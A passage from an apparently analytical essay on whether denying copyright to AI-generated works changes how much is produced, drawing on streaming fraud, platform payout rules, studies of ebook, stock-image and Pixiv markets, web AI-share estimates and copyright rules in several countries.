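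Spotify reports removals, not shares of listening. According to McNeal (2026), in *Spotify's war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, Spotify kept more than 50 million AI "slop" and spam tracks out of its recommendations over a year and has deleted more than 75 million spam tracks altogether. Both totals mix AI music with other kinds of spam, so they cannot be compared with Deezer's.

### The Michael Smith case

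In the best-documented case of streaming fraud, Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, bought hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs from a co-conspirator and uploaded them to Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music, according to the indictment in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). He had automated accounts, or bots, play them from about 2017 to 2024.

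In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of his streaming income. He had 52 cloud accounts running 1,040 bots, and each bot could play about 636 songs a day, for a total of 661,440 daily plays. At an estimated half a cent per play, that came to $3,307.20 a day, according to Popular Science's *Man with AI song catalog 'defrauds' streaming services of $10 million*. Music Business Worldwide gives his annual figure as $1,207,128. The bots needed paid subscriptions, so Smith used large numbers of debit cards to sign them up to discounted family plans, and allegedly put about $1.3 million of the proceeds back into the cards.

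Millions of plays of a few unknown songs would have stood out, so Smith needed a huge catalogue of AI songs to spread the plays over, as Neumeister (2024) reported when prosecutors brought the charges. Spread evenly over 200,000 songs, 661,440 plays a day come to about three per song. No human songwriter could have supplied that many tracks at a price that made the scheme worthwhile.

Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Curcio, *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*, 2026). On 6 October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (U.S. Department of Justice, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*, 2026). Prosecutors had wanted closer to four years. His lawyers argued that the scheme had not really affected any artists or songwriters. Because the royalty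 pool is shared, each probably lost very little, but together they lost about as much as Smith took.

Smith's income did not depend on copyright. His bots played the tracks he chose, so he would have lost no money if a stranger had copied one of his songs. For a fraudster, φ is 1 with or without copyright. If Deezer's estimate is even roughly right, operations like his generated most of the plays of AI music on its service in 2025, and denying copyright gave their owners no reason to stop.

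### What one track has to earn

Suno, a widely used music generator, sold a $10 monthly plan in 2025 that covered up to 500 songs, or two cents a song. At Smith's rate of half a cent per play, an honest uploader recovers that cost after four plays. Under the break-even formula from Yang and Zhang's model, a song that would get 100 plays with full protection is worth making if φ is above 0.04, because two cents is 4% of the 50 cents it would earn.

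Half a cent per play is one man's estimate from 2017, and the true rate varies with the service and the country. The exact rate hardly matters here, because even at a fifth of that estimate the song would need only 20 plays. Distributors charge an annual fee, often for unlimited uploads, so the fee per song shrinks as the catalogue grows. The uploader's main difficulty is finding listeners, and copyright does not help with that.

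### Subscription pools and platform payouts

Kindle Unlimited is Amazon's subscription service for ebooks. Readers pay a monthly fee, and Amazon sets aside a fund each month that it divides among authors according to how many of their pages people read. In recent years the rate has been a little under half a cent a page, so a 200-page book earns somewhat less than a dollar each time a reader finishes it.

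Amazon sets more conditions than an advertising exchange does. Publishers who enroll an ebook in Kindle Unlimited must keep the digital edition off every other site for 90 days at a time. Since September 2023, Amazon has also asked publishers whether a book contains AI-generated text or images, though it accepts books that do. A publisher without copyright can promise not to sell the ebook elsewhere, but it has no copyright claim against a stranger who posts a copy. This would matter for a bestseller, but much less for an air fryer guide that earns a few dollars a month from subscribers who find it by searching the Kindle store.

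*Creative Labor and Platform Capitalism* (Tang, 2026) traces how social media creators came to rely on shares of advertising revenue, payouts from TikTok, paid newsletters and work made directly for brands. Tang's subject is creators' weak bargaining position, but her account is relevant here because very little of the income she lists depends on suing copiers. A video earns money when the platform's algorithm shows it to people, and its creator must stay on good terms with the platform to keep getting paid.

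These payouts can be enough to start a wave of synthetic content. During the 2026 football World Cup, European fact-checkers found unlabelled AI images of sexualised female fans going viral in at least seven countries. The European Digital Media Observatory, a network of fact-checkers and researchers, named platforms' payment schemes as the main driver, according to EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub*. The accounts often sent viewers on to paid sites such as OnlyFans. Anyone could have reposted the images, but the accounts made money by holding viewers' attention and directing them to other sites.

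### Direct sales and commissions

Someone who sells an AI image or ebook directly to buyers earns money until copies appear, and sometimes afterwards, because many buyers never look for a cheaper copy. American law gave most foreign authors no copyright until 1891, yet American publishers paid British writers for early proofs so that they could start selling before their rivals. Income from this head start had to cover typesetting, paper and the author's fee, whereas a seller of AI posters has to cover only a few cents and the time taken to list the item.

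A person who makes AI work on commission is paid once, on delivery. Whether the client asks about ownership depends on how they plan to use the work. A restaurant that commissions a menu picture loses nothing if somebody copies it. A toy company that wants to license a character for ten years needs to stop others from using it, so it will pay less for a character that anyone can use, or hire an illustrator instead. Tang describes comic-book illustrators and Hollywood writers as handing over all ownership in exchange for payment, but someone who delivers a raw AI output has no copyright to hand over.

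Brookings bases its case for protection on this second kind of client. It predicts that media companies without copyright in AI material will keep employing experienced creative workers, and treats that as an effect copyright was never meant to produce. The prediction is plausible for makers of films, games and published fiction, but other companies mass-produce web articles about products such as air fryers. Denying copyright may therefore hold back the more careful commercial users of AI while barely affecting the mass producers.

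### How payers restrict the flow

Because so much of the income passes through a few companies, changes in their payment rules can alter φ immediately without any change in the law. Most of these rules concern volume, repetition or fake audiences. Few of the companies have published figures that show whether the rules reduce the amount of AI content.

Since 2024 Spotify has paid no recording royalties on a track with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous twelve months. This raises the number of plays the two-cent song above needs to cover its generation cost from four to 1,000. A song with 1,000 plays earns $5, enough to generate 250 songs, so a mass uploader still breaks even on generation if one track in 250 reaches the threshold. The threshold hurts a fraud like Smith's more. His planned plays, spread over 200,000 songs and divided equally among four services, come to about 300 a year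 for each song on each service, well below the minimum. A fraudster now has to concentrate fake plays on fewer songs, which makes the fraud easier to spot. Spotify does not appear to have published an estimate of how many AI uploads the threshold has prevented.

Removing tracks from recommendations reduces their income by shrinking their audience. Deezer has done this to every track it identifies as fully AI-generated, more than 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026, and it pays nothing for plays it finds to be manipulated. In July 2026, PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reported that Deezer had also begun deleting AI tracks that uploaders use for fraud and those that nobody has played for six months. Deezer plans a switch that lets subscribers remove AI music from search results. AI tracks with real listeners still earn royalties, and Deezer describes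 withdrawing those royalties only as a possible future step. In August 2026, Spotify announced an "AI Persona" badge for fully AI-generated artists and said it would exclude their music from its recommendations, according to Stereogum's *Spotify Announces Badge For "AI Personas," Will Exclude Their Music From Recommendations* (2026).

Deezer's experience is the closest thing to a measurement of how keeping AI music out of recommendations affects uploads, and it is discouraging. Daily AI uploads rose about ninefold while the service had this rule. They might have risen even faster without it, and AI music's small share of plays suggests that the rule may have protected the royalty pool. One likely reason for the growth is that a distributor sends each track to every major service for the same fee, so an uploader who expects no income from Deezer has no reason to leave it out.

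In September 2023, Amazon limited self-publishers to three new titles a day. One account can still publish 1,095 books a year, far more than any human author writes, so the limit can affect only the largest operations. Amazon has not reported what effect the limit has had.

Video platforms and search engines restrict repetitive content. In July 2025 YouTube clarified that mass-produced and repetitive videos do not qualify for a share of advertising revenue, but it did not say how many channels lost income. Since March 2024 Google's search rules have prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means publishing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or models write them. Google later estimated that this and related changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45%. That estimate does not measure how much content farms publish, and both NewsGuard's and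 Manach's counts kept rising afterwards.

A content farm that loses its place in search results may still find readers through chatbots. Before the American midterm elections of 2026, a network of websites of unknown origin posed as local newspapers and promoted Democratic candidates in important House races. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that Google's products avoided promoting the sites, but ChatGPT drew on them in its answers. The network's purpose seems to have been political, but a commercial farm could gain visitors in the same way.

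Advertisers have more direct control over what farms earn. Companies can use NewsGuard's list in their ad-buying software to avoid bidding for space on listed sites. NewsGuard has not published how much revenue the farms have lost as a result. The best evidence that such refusals work comes from the Association of National Advertisers, which found that the share of spending on sites built for advertising fell from 15% in 2023 to roughly 6% in 2024, after its first report embarrassed the industry. These figures include sites written by people, and the operators may have moved to sites that nobody had yet classified.

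Unlike the other payers, collecting societies, which gather royalties for songwriters, do ask about human authorship. In October 2025 the American societies ASCAP and BMI and their Canadian counterpart SOCAN announced that they would register songs made partly with AI but not songs made entirely by it. The rule follows from copyright law, since a society licenses its members' copyrights and a fully AI-made song may have none. The rule removes only the smaller part of a stream's income, because streaming services pay separately for the song and the recording, and the recording receives more. It also depends heavily on members' honesty, because someone who typed a one-line prompt can claim to have written the lyrics. The societies have not reported how many songs they have turned away.

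## How much AI content has appeared without copyright protection

Income that doesn't depend on copyright has been enough to attract producers of AI content on a very large scale, and not only to content farms and streaming services that pay by the visit or the play. Researchers have measured the growth of this content in Amazon's ebook store, on two image platforms and across the open web. Few producers have a firm claim to what a model contributed, but many of the works also contain human writing that the law protects, so their growth is limited evidence about the effect of copyright.

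### Ebooks on Amazon

About 100,000 new English-language ebooks appeared on Amazon each month until mid-2022, and more than 300,000 a month by late 2025, according to *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026). No public register lists every new ebook, so the paper used Amazon's search page to count new titles in each of 30 categories for each month from 2020 to 2025. The monthly figures are approximate because Amazon rounds its larger totals, but the increase is too large for rounding to explain. Practical nonfiction grew fastest. The busiest month for travel books in 2025 had 9.1 times as many new titles as the busiest month in 2022, and for self-help the multiple was 5.3.

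To estimate how much of this came from AI, the two economists collected previews of about 1,000 words from 48,193 randomly chosen books. They ran the previews through a detector from Pangram Labs, whose software NewsGuard uses to find content farms, and counted a book as AI if the detector found any AI text in its preview. The AI share of new titles was close to zero through 2022. It reached 30% during 2023, 45% during 2024 and more than 60% during 2025.

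A simple calculation that does not use a detector supports these figures. It assumes that people would have kept releasing books at the 2022 rate of about 100,000 a month, and that AI accounts for everything above that. In a month with 300,000 releases, the AI share would then be about two thirds. The two methods could easily have disagreed, but their results track each other closely over the whole period.

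Most of the AI books attract very few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel measure a book's quality by how many people use it, and they estimate use from the number of ratings buyers leave, which closely follows sales. AI books in the sample averaged 5.9 ratings, against 81.9 for the others. Part of the gap exists because AI books are newer, but they still drew about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month. They also had lower star ratings (4.22 against 4.46) and cost about half as much.

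The average quality of new books fell after 2022, but so many more were released that the 500th-best new book in a typical category and month got better, though the best 200 did not improve.

Reimers and Waldfogel estimated how much AI books added to consumer surplus, the benefit that readers get from books beyond what they pay. They inferred each book's appeal from its ratings, then compared the surplus from all of a year's releases with the surplus from only those without AI text. AI books added 0.44% in 2023, 3.26% in 2024 and 7.23% in 2025. The 2025 estimate ranges from 3.2% to 9.8%, depending on how readily readers accept one book in place of another.

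This type of calculation can never produce a negative result, because it assumes that readers lose nothing by ignoring an extra title. The 7% gain therefore doesn't account for the time they spend sorting through weak books. Even without that deduction, the gain is small, given that it took more than half of the titles released in 2025 to produce it.

Much of the quality gap comes from who uses AI. In eight narrower subcategories that Reimers and Waldfogel covered in full, more than 40% of recent books by newcomers contained AI text, compared with about 10% of books by authors who had published before 2023. Among these established authors, those whose earlier books had done poorly were more likely to use AI. When an author published books both with and without AI in 2023, the AI books drew about 35% fewer ratings, a much smaller gap than the one between AI books and other books in general.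 The gap between the same author's AI and non-AI books narrowed over the next two years, which Reimers and Waldfogel attribute mainly to better models.

Reimers and Waldfogel find that established authors, who started between 2010 and 2022, published at a steady rate until mid-2023 and more from 2024 onwards, after adjusting for the usual decline in output over a career. Some of the increase may be AI work, because the count includes every book these authors released.

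### What happened to other authors' sales

An author can publish more books and still earn less from each. Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied book sales in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*. They matched a random sample of 14,419 self-published novels, in genres such as romance, fantasy and crime, to daily sales records supplied by one of the five largest publishers. The novels were released between January 2023 and March 2026. The researchers obtained the full text of every book and measured how much of it Pangram's detector flagged as AI-generated. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text.

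| Detected AI text | Share of titles | Share of units sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% of the book | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| More than 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

The AI share of titles is much lower here than in the Amazon-wide sample. Romance and general fiction are among the categories that AI has entered least, and Chakrabarty and colleagues left out books with almost no sales activity, which probably removed many AI titles.

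By early 2026, the study's catalogue held 38.3 times as many released books as in early 2023, and 19.2 times as many titles sold at least one copy per quarter. Revenue, however, was only 8.9 times as high. These multiples exaggerate the growth because the sample contains no books from before January 2023 and so starts almost empty. If authors had released the same number of books every quarter, the catalogue would still have reached 13 times its first-quarter size by early 2026. Revenue per selling title would probably have fallen as well, because by 2026 most titles were past their launch, when books usually sell best.

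For a fairer comparison, Chakrabarty and colleagues counted each book's revenue only from pre-orders and roughly its first three months on sale, then compared books released in 2023 with those released in 2025. Revenue per selling title fell in six of the eight genres. Among books with no detected AI text, it fell in seven, so low-earning AI titles pulling down the average cannot fully explain the decline.

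The researchers call this dilution, meaning that each book earns less when many substitutes enter the market. As support, they cite the only one of eight genre groups in which books without AI text earned more. In that group, which combines fantasy, supernatural fiction and horror, AI text arrived latest and was least common, and revenue per book rose by 35%. One exception is weak evidence, since genres differ in many other ways. Revenue per book also rose across the board in 2024, when AI books were already multiplying, and dilution alone would not explain that. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their comparisons as observational, and the results are best treated as consistent with dilution, not as proof of it.

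Kindle Unlimited seems to intensify competition from AI books. Books without AI text hold a larger share of sales than AI-heavy ones in every type of genre, but their lead is 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles are available through the subscription. Chakrabarty and colleagues explain that subscribers borrow from one shared pool, so every new AI title competes with the other books in it. Buyers may also be more likely than subscribers to stay with familiar names, because they lose several dollars on a bad novel, while a subscriber loses a few minutes.

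The two book studies are compatible. Reimers and Waldfogel count the books that established authors release and the ratings that human-written books receive across the whole store, and neither has fallen. Chakrabarty and colleagues measure launch revenue per title in genre fiction, where loyal readers buy often and AI books compete for the same places on the bestseller lists. An author in that market might respond to lower earnings per book by writing more books.

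A few AI-heavy books have done very well. The most successful one in the sample sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000 within a year, before Amazon's commission. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass writes that Bill Johns has put 445 books written by ChatGPT on sale. Some of them have never sold a copy. Johns tries to add ten a week, which Krass gives as Amazon's maximum. That is about half the rate Amazon allowed in 2023, when the limit was three a day.

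### Stock photographs and anime art

Image platforms offer cleaner evidence than bookshops because some began accepting AI work on a known date and required uploaders to label it. Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, studied one of the largest marketplaces for stock images, the ready-made pictures that businesses and journalists license. In December 2022 it began accepting AI images if uploaders labelled them. It continued to ban AI images featuring real brands, mainly because of copyright concerns.

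Goldberg and Lam used the ban on brand pictures to form a control group. They treated each search keyword as a small market and compared 1,445 ordinary keywords, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand keywords, such as "Starbucks". The two groups had moved together before AI images were allowed, but afterwards the ordinary markets pulled away from the brand markets. Assuming the groups would otherwise have kept moving together, the difference between them estimates the effect of allowing AI images.

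New images rose by about 78% a month and the number of active artists by 88%. The number of artists working without AI fell by about 23%, and they uploaded roughly 800 fewer images a month. Total sales grew by 39%, although sales of non-AI images fell substantially. In small, specialised markets, almost all production shifted to AI. The marketplace does not publish sales figures, so Goldberg and Lam recorded whether each image had ever sold, but not how often. They consider this measure a close substitute because 73% of the images had never sold.

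The marketplace set one price for every image and paid artists 33% of it whether or not they had used AI. In effect, it set φ, the strength of protection, at 1 by contract for each licence sold. It also accepted AI images even though it required uploaders to own their images outright, a condition that a raw AI image can hardly meet under American law. Customers were paying for convenient search, a dependable supplier and permission to use the file, and they got all three with an AI image.

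Goldberg and Lam measured the effect of a private company's decision to accept AI images. Their estimate shows how much depends on a platform's rules, but not what copyright would have added, because the law on AI images was the same before and after December 2022, and the same for an image of a tennis ball as for one of a Starbucks cup.

*Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) found a similar retreat among artists on Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. In October 2022 an American company launched NovelAI's image generator, which was unusually good at this style. It was much better at single illustrations than at comics, where a character has to look the same in every panel. A month later, AI made about 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv but only 4% of new comics. The study therefore used comic artists as the control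 group for illustrators.

By March 2023, illustrators who were on the site before the launch were uploading 10.1% less than predicted from the trend among comic artists. The fall was 14.3% among those who used their posts to sell subscriptions, books or other work. Illustrations also received fewer bookmarks per post, a measure of viewers' attention. Uploads fell most among illustrators who specialised in franchises that AI users favoured, which suggests they were reacting to competition and not only to general alarm about AI.

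Illustrators who arrived after the launch posted 89.5% of all AI content. Those who relied on AI uploaded about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators. Fewer than 0.5% of established illustrators switched to AI as their main tool.

Kim and colleagues had no sales data, and their study covers only the first six months of a generator that later models have far surpassed. Pixiv is a useful case because many artists there had weak rights in their own work even before AI arrived. Nearly three quarters of the human illustrations in the sample show characters from existing franchises such as Pokémon, which other people own. When AI users joined the site, the artists behind these illustrations already depended on attracting viewers who might subscribe or commission a picture.

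Human output fell on both image platforms, while established book authors published more. The difference may be due to the quality of the tools. In 2023, a generator could produce a finished stock picture, but AI books were plainly worse than human ones. If tool quality is the reason, the better models of 2026 could move the book market closer to the decline seen in images.

### AI text on the open web

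Estimates of how much of the web is AI-generated range from a tenth to a half, mostly because researchers count different things. Some count only new pages, while others count every page a crawler finds, including those from before 2022.

For *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) sampled websites by the month in which the Internet Archive first saved them, from August 2022 to May 2025. By May 2025, a model had written or helped to write about 35% of the newly archived websites. They kept only pages in English and ran an AI detector on the longest paragraph of each, so they would miss an AI passage elsewhere on the page. The Archive may also first save a page long after its publication.

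The marketing agency Graphite looked at a narrower group of pages and found a higher share. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) reports that close to half of new articles, blog posts and list-style pieces have been written mainly by AI for more than a year, with no further rise. According to The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026), the share was 36% one year after ChatGPT's launch and 48% after two years. Graphite covered articles of at least 100 words, the format that people most often produce in bulk, so its estimate does not apply to the whole web. The Star suggests that growth stopped because AI articles do much worse than human ones in search results.

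Two studies estimated how much of the web's content at a given moment involved AI. Both used Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive that scans the public web about once a month and supplies much of AI developers' training text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Pew Research Center, found signs of AI writing or heavy editing on 10% of English pages in July 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) put the share at about 24% of pages in all languages a month later.

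| Source | Pages counted | Date | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages | First half of 2025 | About 35% |
| Axios, on Graphite's analysis | New articles, blog posts and lists | 2025 to early 2026 | About 50% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | All English pages | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's launch | July 2026 | 35% |
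| Visokay and colleagues | All pages, any language | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages entirely in English | August 2026 | 32.8% |

Pew Research Center's figure of 35% for recent pages covers only pages with a publication date in their code. According to the methodology for *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, only 10% to 15% of pages have such a date, and they are not a random selection. They probably include a larger share of news sites and blogs than the web as a whole.

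The gap between 10% and 32.8% for English pages is harder to explain, since both teams used the same free version of Pangram's detector on the same archive. Detectors miss some AI text and wrongly flag some human text. On English pages the free version catches about 73% of texts written entirely by AI, according to the benchmarks that Visokay and colleagues used, and in Pew's samples it flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. If the detector flags 10% of pages, the corrected share is

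(0.10 − 0.01) / (0.73 − 0.01)

or about 12.5%, which is still far below 32.8%.

Other choices must account for the rest. Pew used a stricter cut-off for counting a page. Visokay and colleagues used a looser one, which flagged 4.5% of purely English pages from before 2022, and then subtracted the false alarms with a statistical model. They also removed menus and other standard text and ignored pages with fewer than 500 characters left. Pew ran the detector on the whole text of each page, where menus may keep it from finding an AI passage. Visokay and colleagues' correction is more complete, and their second detector works on a different principle. Still, the share of English pages with AI text depends on how much AI involvement a page needs to be counted.

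Nearly all of these estimates, including those for books, rely on Pangram's software, so a flaw in it would affect them all. The commercial version seems very unlikely to mistake human writing for AI. When Visokay and colleagues ran it on 20,100 pages from before 2022, it flagged two. Its weakness in other languages is a bigger concern, as the free version caught only 36% of AI texts in a multilingual test. The 17% figure for pages without any English is therefore much less certain than the English one.

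The AI share of all web pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since then. If a steady half of new pages came from AI, as Graphite's plateau suggests, the share among all pages would keep rising as new pages replaced old ones, but more and more slowly as it approached a half. Since growth sped up instead, AI text has probably been spreading to pages outside Graphite's selection, such as shop listings and company sites, or into older pages that their owners have rewritten.

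Visokay and colleagues' ranking of websites by how many important sites link to them supports this. Among the few hundred best connected, such as Wikimedia and Yahoo, 11.6% of pages contained AI text, compared with 27.5% among the least connected. The two lowest tiers, which hold 99% of all websites, produced 78.8% of the growth since 2021. They include content farms, but also hair salons, roofing contractors and dog walkers. A salon that has a chatbot write its home page wants to sell haircuts and has no use for copyright in the text, so changing the ownership rule would not alter its decision.

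### How far the growth bears on copyright

The book, image and web figures are enough to show that people will produce AI content in bulk even if they cannot own it. Monthly ebook releases tripled while the U.S. Copyright Office was refusing to protect raw AI output. Reimers and Waldfogel note that U.S. copyright registrations of books and similar texts rose only from 152,000 in 2020 to 156,000 in 2024. Registration normally comes before a lawsuit, so the new publishers were evidently not preparing to enforce any copyright. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because self-publishers seldom registered their books before AI either.

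This evidence does not show how much more people would have produced with full protection. If ownership would have raised ebook releases in late 2025 from 300,000 a month to 400,000, Amazon's figures would still be the same, because they cover only what happened under the existing rule. Over the same three years, generation costs fell, models improved and publishers learned to use them, while the American rule did not change, so the growth cannot be used to estimate the effect of protection.

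Genre fiction sales give a rough idea of what producers of AI books could earn. By the shares in the table above, a novel with more than 25% AI text earned about half as much at launch as a novel with none. If AI-heavy novels are as good on average as the others, φ was at least 0.49 in this market. Their lower ratings elsewhere on Amazon suggest that poorer quality explains part of the shortfall, so φ may be higher. In Yang and Zhang's worked example, everyone found it worthwhile to make something once φ passed about 0.35. The estimate applies only to books that sold reasonably well, and φ hardly matters for the many titles that sell nothing.

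Some of this income may come from work in which the producers do hold rights. The 17.1% of novels with a little AI text are mostly human work, and their authors own the parts they wrote. Even a book in the highest band may be three-quarters human. The web estimates also combine AI-written text with text that AI only edited, and a person who writes a page and has a chatbot polish it keeps most of the copyright. Mixed works are much rarer in Reimers and Waldfogel's sample, where the detector classified only about 5% of books as partly AI, but a 1,000-word preview can easily miss an AI-written chapter. The purely synthetic share is therefore smaller than the headline figures, but nobody has measured by how much.

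Secrecy may protect the rest, because Amazon does not tell customers what publishers disclose to it about AI content. Someone who wanted to reprint the $643,000 novel could not tell whether anyone owned it, and would risk an expensive lawsuit by guessing wrong. That uncertainty could be one reason the novel kept selling, although Brookings expected rivals to copy any popular AI book at once and give it away. As long as buyers and rivals cannot recognise AI text, its publisher gets much of the practical benefit of copyright without holding it. The growth of the past three years happened under a rule that denied protection on paper but was seldom tested, so it is a poor guide to what would happen if everyone knew which works were free to copy.

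## Tests of whether the ownership rule changes output

Growth in output under an unchanged rule cannot show what would have happened under a different one, so a test needs a time or place where the rule differs and most other things stay the same. Researchers have found very few such cases. One study followed prices after an American court ruling, and another counted copyright registrations in two countries. Britain and Ukraine grant rights in works with no human author but don't require registration, so there is no official count of these works. Older evidence on databases and opera is better measured, but those cases are less similar to AI output.

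### The price of commissioned AI art

On 18 August 2023 a federal district court upheld the Copyright Office's refusal to register Stephen Thaler's machine-made picture. *AI art in the gig economy* (Li, Cheah and Kim, 2025, *Decision Support Systems*) examines the ruling's effect on freelancers. According to Yang and Zhang, who cite the study, prices for AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after the ruling. They do not report what happened to the number of projects or sellers.

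One would expect a fall in price if clients had been paying partly for exclusivity. But commissioned art is one of the markets where ownership should matter most, so a content farm would probably lose much less than 32%.

The ruling also changed beliefs about the law more than the law itself. The Copyright Office had already refused Thaler's application, and in March 2023 it had told applicants to disclaim material generated by AI. Many clients probably first learned of the rule from news of the case. Some may have overreacted, because the ruling did not affect a freelancer's rights in creative edits to an output.

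A fall in price does not by itself determine how much output falls. If clients pay less for AI art because they can no longer buy exclusivity, some sellers will stop offering it, but how many depends on how close they were to breaking even. The two imaginary content farms described earlier, which each spent one cent per article, would also respond differently if every article earned 32% less. The farm whose earnings tail off slowly would cut its daily output from 1,000 articles to 680, while the farm whose readers run out at about a thousand articles would go from 990 to 985.

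Prices can also fall while output rises. If better tools bring in more sellers, competition lowers prices and clients buy more pictures. Image generators kept improving after the ruling, and in October 2023 OpenAI added a new one, DALL-E 3, to ChatGPT, which let clients make pictures themselves. To separate the ruling from these changes, a study needs a comparison group that the tools affected equally but the ruling did not affect. Handmade illustration is the obvious candidate, but clients who need ownership may have switched to human artists after the ruling and pushed up their prices. The gap between the two groups would then exaggerate the fall in AI art prices.

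A change in the mix of jobs can also move the average price. For example, 100 AI art projects might consist of 20 characters at $300 each and 80 blog pictures at $50 each, for an average of $100. If 14 of the character clients go elsewhere, the average drops to about $67, although nobody has changed their prices and the number of projects has fallen by only 14%.

In Yang and Zhang's model, the same fall in price would reduce AI art by different amounts depending on how strong protection was to begin with. Suppose the whole 32% fall in price came from a drop in φ, the strength of protection. If φ started at 0.6 in their worked example, it would drop to about 0.41, and the number of creators using AI would fall by about a sixth, from 74 in every 100 to 61. The 13 who gave up AI would go back to working by hand, so the total number of works would stay the same. If φ started at 0.4, it would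 drop to about 0.27, the number using AI would fall by well over a third, from 61 to 37, and 17 of the 100 creators would stop making anything.

### Registrations in the United States and Canada

Patrick Goold, a law professor, looked for a difference in the quantity of output between two countries whose copyright offices treat AI works differently. The American office registers only human contributions, while Canada's is arguably more liberal. In 2021 the Canadian office listed an AI painting app as co-author when it registered *Suryast*, the van Gogh-style picture that the American office refused. It has since registered some works described as entirely AI-generated.

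Three major image generators had become available by August 2022. In *Generative AI and creativity*, Goold (2024) expected American registrations of visual works to fall after that date because some artists would switch to AI and lose their eligibility. Goold expected Canadian registrations to rise because artists there could make more with AI and still register the results.

Between January 2017 and December 2023, American registrations averaged about 766 fewer per month after August 2022 than before, a statistically significant difference. But Goold then repeated the calculation with an arbitrary date, August 2019, long before the generators existed, and found a drop of about 576 per month.

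The second result greatly weakens the first. If an 84-month series falls by the same amount every month, the gap between the average before a date and the average after it is always 42 times the monthly fall, wherever the date is placed. A steady decline of about 14 registrations a month would therefore produce a gap of 576 for both August 2019 and August 2022. That leaves about 190 a month, a quarter of the original figure, that the generators or something else could explain.

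Slow record-keeping could explain the whole gap. When Goold collected the data in spring 2024, the American register showed 1,648 visual works for January, 221 for February and 8 for March, which suggests that entries appear months late. If the records for late 2023 were also incomplete, roughly 3,000 missing entries would account for the remaining gap.

The Canadian figures are inconclusive. Monthly registrations of artistic works were 6 higher after August 2022, about 3% of the monthly total in early 2024. If the date made no difference, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 72% of the time. Goold concluded that the exercise revealed "not very much" about creativity, and that people should be careful with claims that human artists need protection from ruinous AI competition.

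The comparison would have failed even with better data, because registrations count claims to ownership, not works. An American who replaces ten paintings a year with a thousand raw Midjourney images goes from ten registrable works to none, so registrations would fall while output rose a hundredfold. A Canadian who did the same could register the images, and registrations would rise. Goold's hypothesis could therefore be correct even if the rule had no effect on how much anyone made.

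Registration counts miss much of the output for other reasons too. Most artists never register anything, and those who do usually expect the work to earn money, so the cheapest AI content is the least likely to appear. In the United States, a single registration can cover as many as 750 photographs. The incentive to register also differs between the United States, where registration matters more for suing, and Canada, where it only serves as evidence of ownership.

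### The British right since 1988

Britain has had a right in computer-generated works for longer than generative AI has existed, but there is almost no measurable evidence of its effects. In *Mind the Ownership Gap*, Kamocki, Bond and colleagues explain that Parliament had works such as satellite photographs in mind, and that courts have issued very few decisions on the provision. They also find little evidence from Britain that a property right solves the problems people now hope it would solve for AI.

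The best-known case is *Nova Productions v. Mazooma Games*, from 2006, about a pool video game in which a computer drew each image on the screen in response to the player's moves. The High Court held that the game's designer, not the player, had made the arrangements for those images, and that the player had contributed nothing artistic. This reasoning might favour the company that built an image generator over the user who typed the prompt. A British content farm could not be confident that it owned its output, although the company's terms would normally pass on whatever rights the company had.

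A right may have an effect even if it leads to few lawsuits, since owners may license works quietly and rivals may leave them alone because they know the law. Nobody can check this in Britain, which has no copyright register. The rule has also stayed the same since 1988, so there is no earlier period to compare with the generative AI years.

A comparison between countries would have a different problem, because the law that governs copying is generally the law of the place where the copying happens. Ireland, New Zealand and South Africa have provisions like Britain's, while Australian courts insist on a human author, so a study could compare Britain with Australia. But if an American shop copied an AI-written travel guide, a publisher in Manchester would probably have no better claim than one in Sydney. Since publishers in both cities sell on the same American platforms, the difference between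 their home laws may barely affect their income.

The government had no measurement of the right's effects in either its 2022 or its 2026 review, and it reached different conclusions. In 2022 ministers kept the right because they had no evidence that it was harmful and because a change "could have unintended consequences". In March 2026 they proposed to remove it unless evidence of its value appears.

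Repeal would at least give researchers a date for a before-and-after study. The study might find no effect even if ownership matters a great deal, because no British court has applied the provision to generative AI, and producers who never relied on a right are unlikely to change their behaviour when they lose it.

### Ukraine's special right

Ukraine has gone further than Britain by creating a new right for machine output. Its parliament adopted a new copyright law on 1 December 2022, one day after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the law took effect a month later. Article 33 covers "non-original objects" that a computer program generates without a person's direct participation, provided they differ from similar objects that already exist. The right is *sui generis* (separate from ordinary copyright), lasts 25 years and includes no moral rights, such as the right to be named as author.

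In Ukraine, the right to an AI output belongs to whoever owns the program or holds a licence to use it. A licensed user can therefore own a raw output without proving any creative effort, whereas a Chinese court would require that proof. If ownership encourages mass production, Ukraine's rule should encourage it more than China's.

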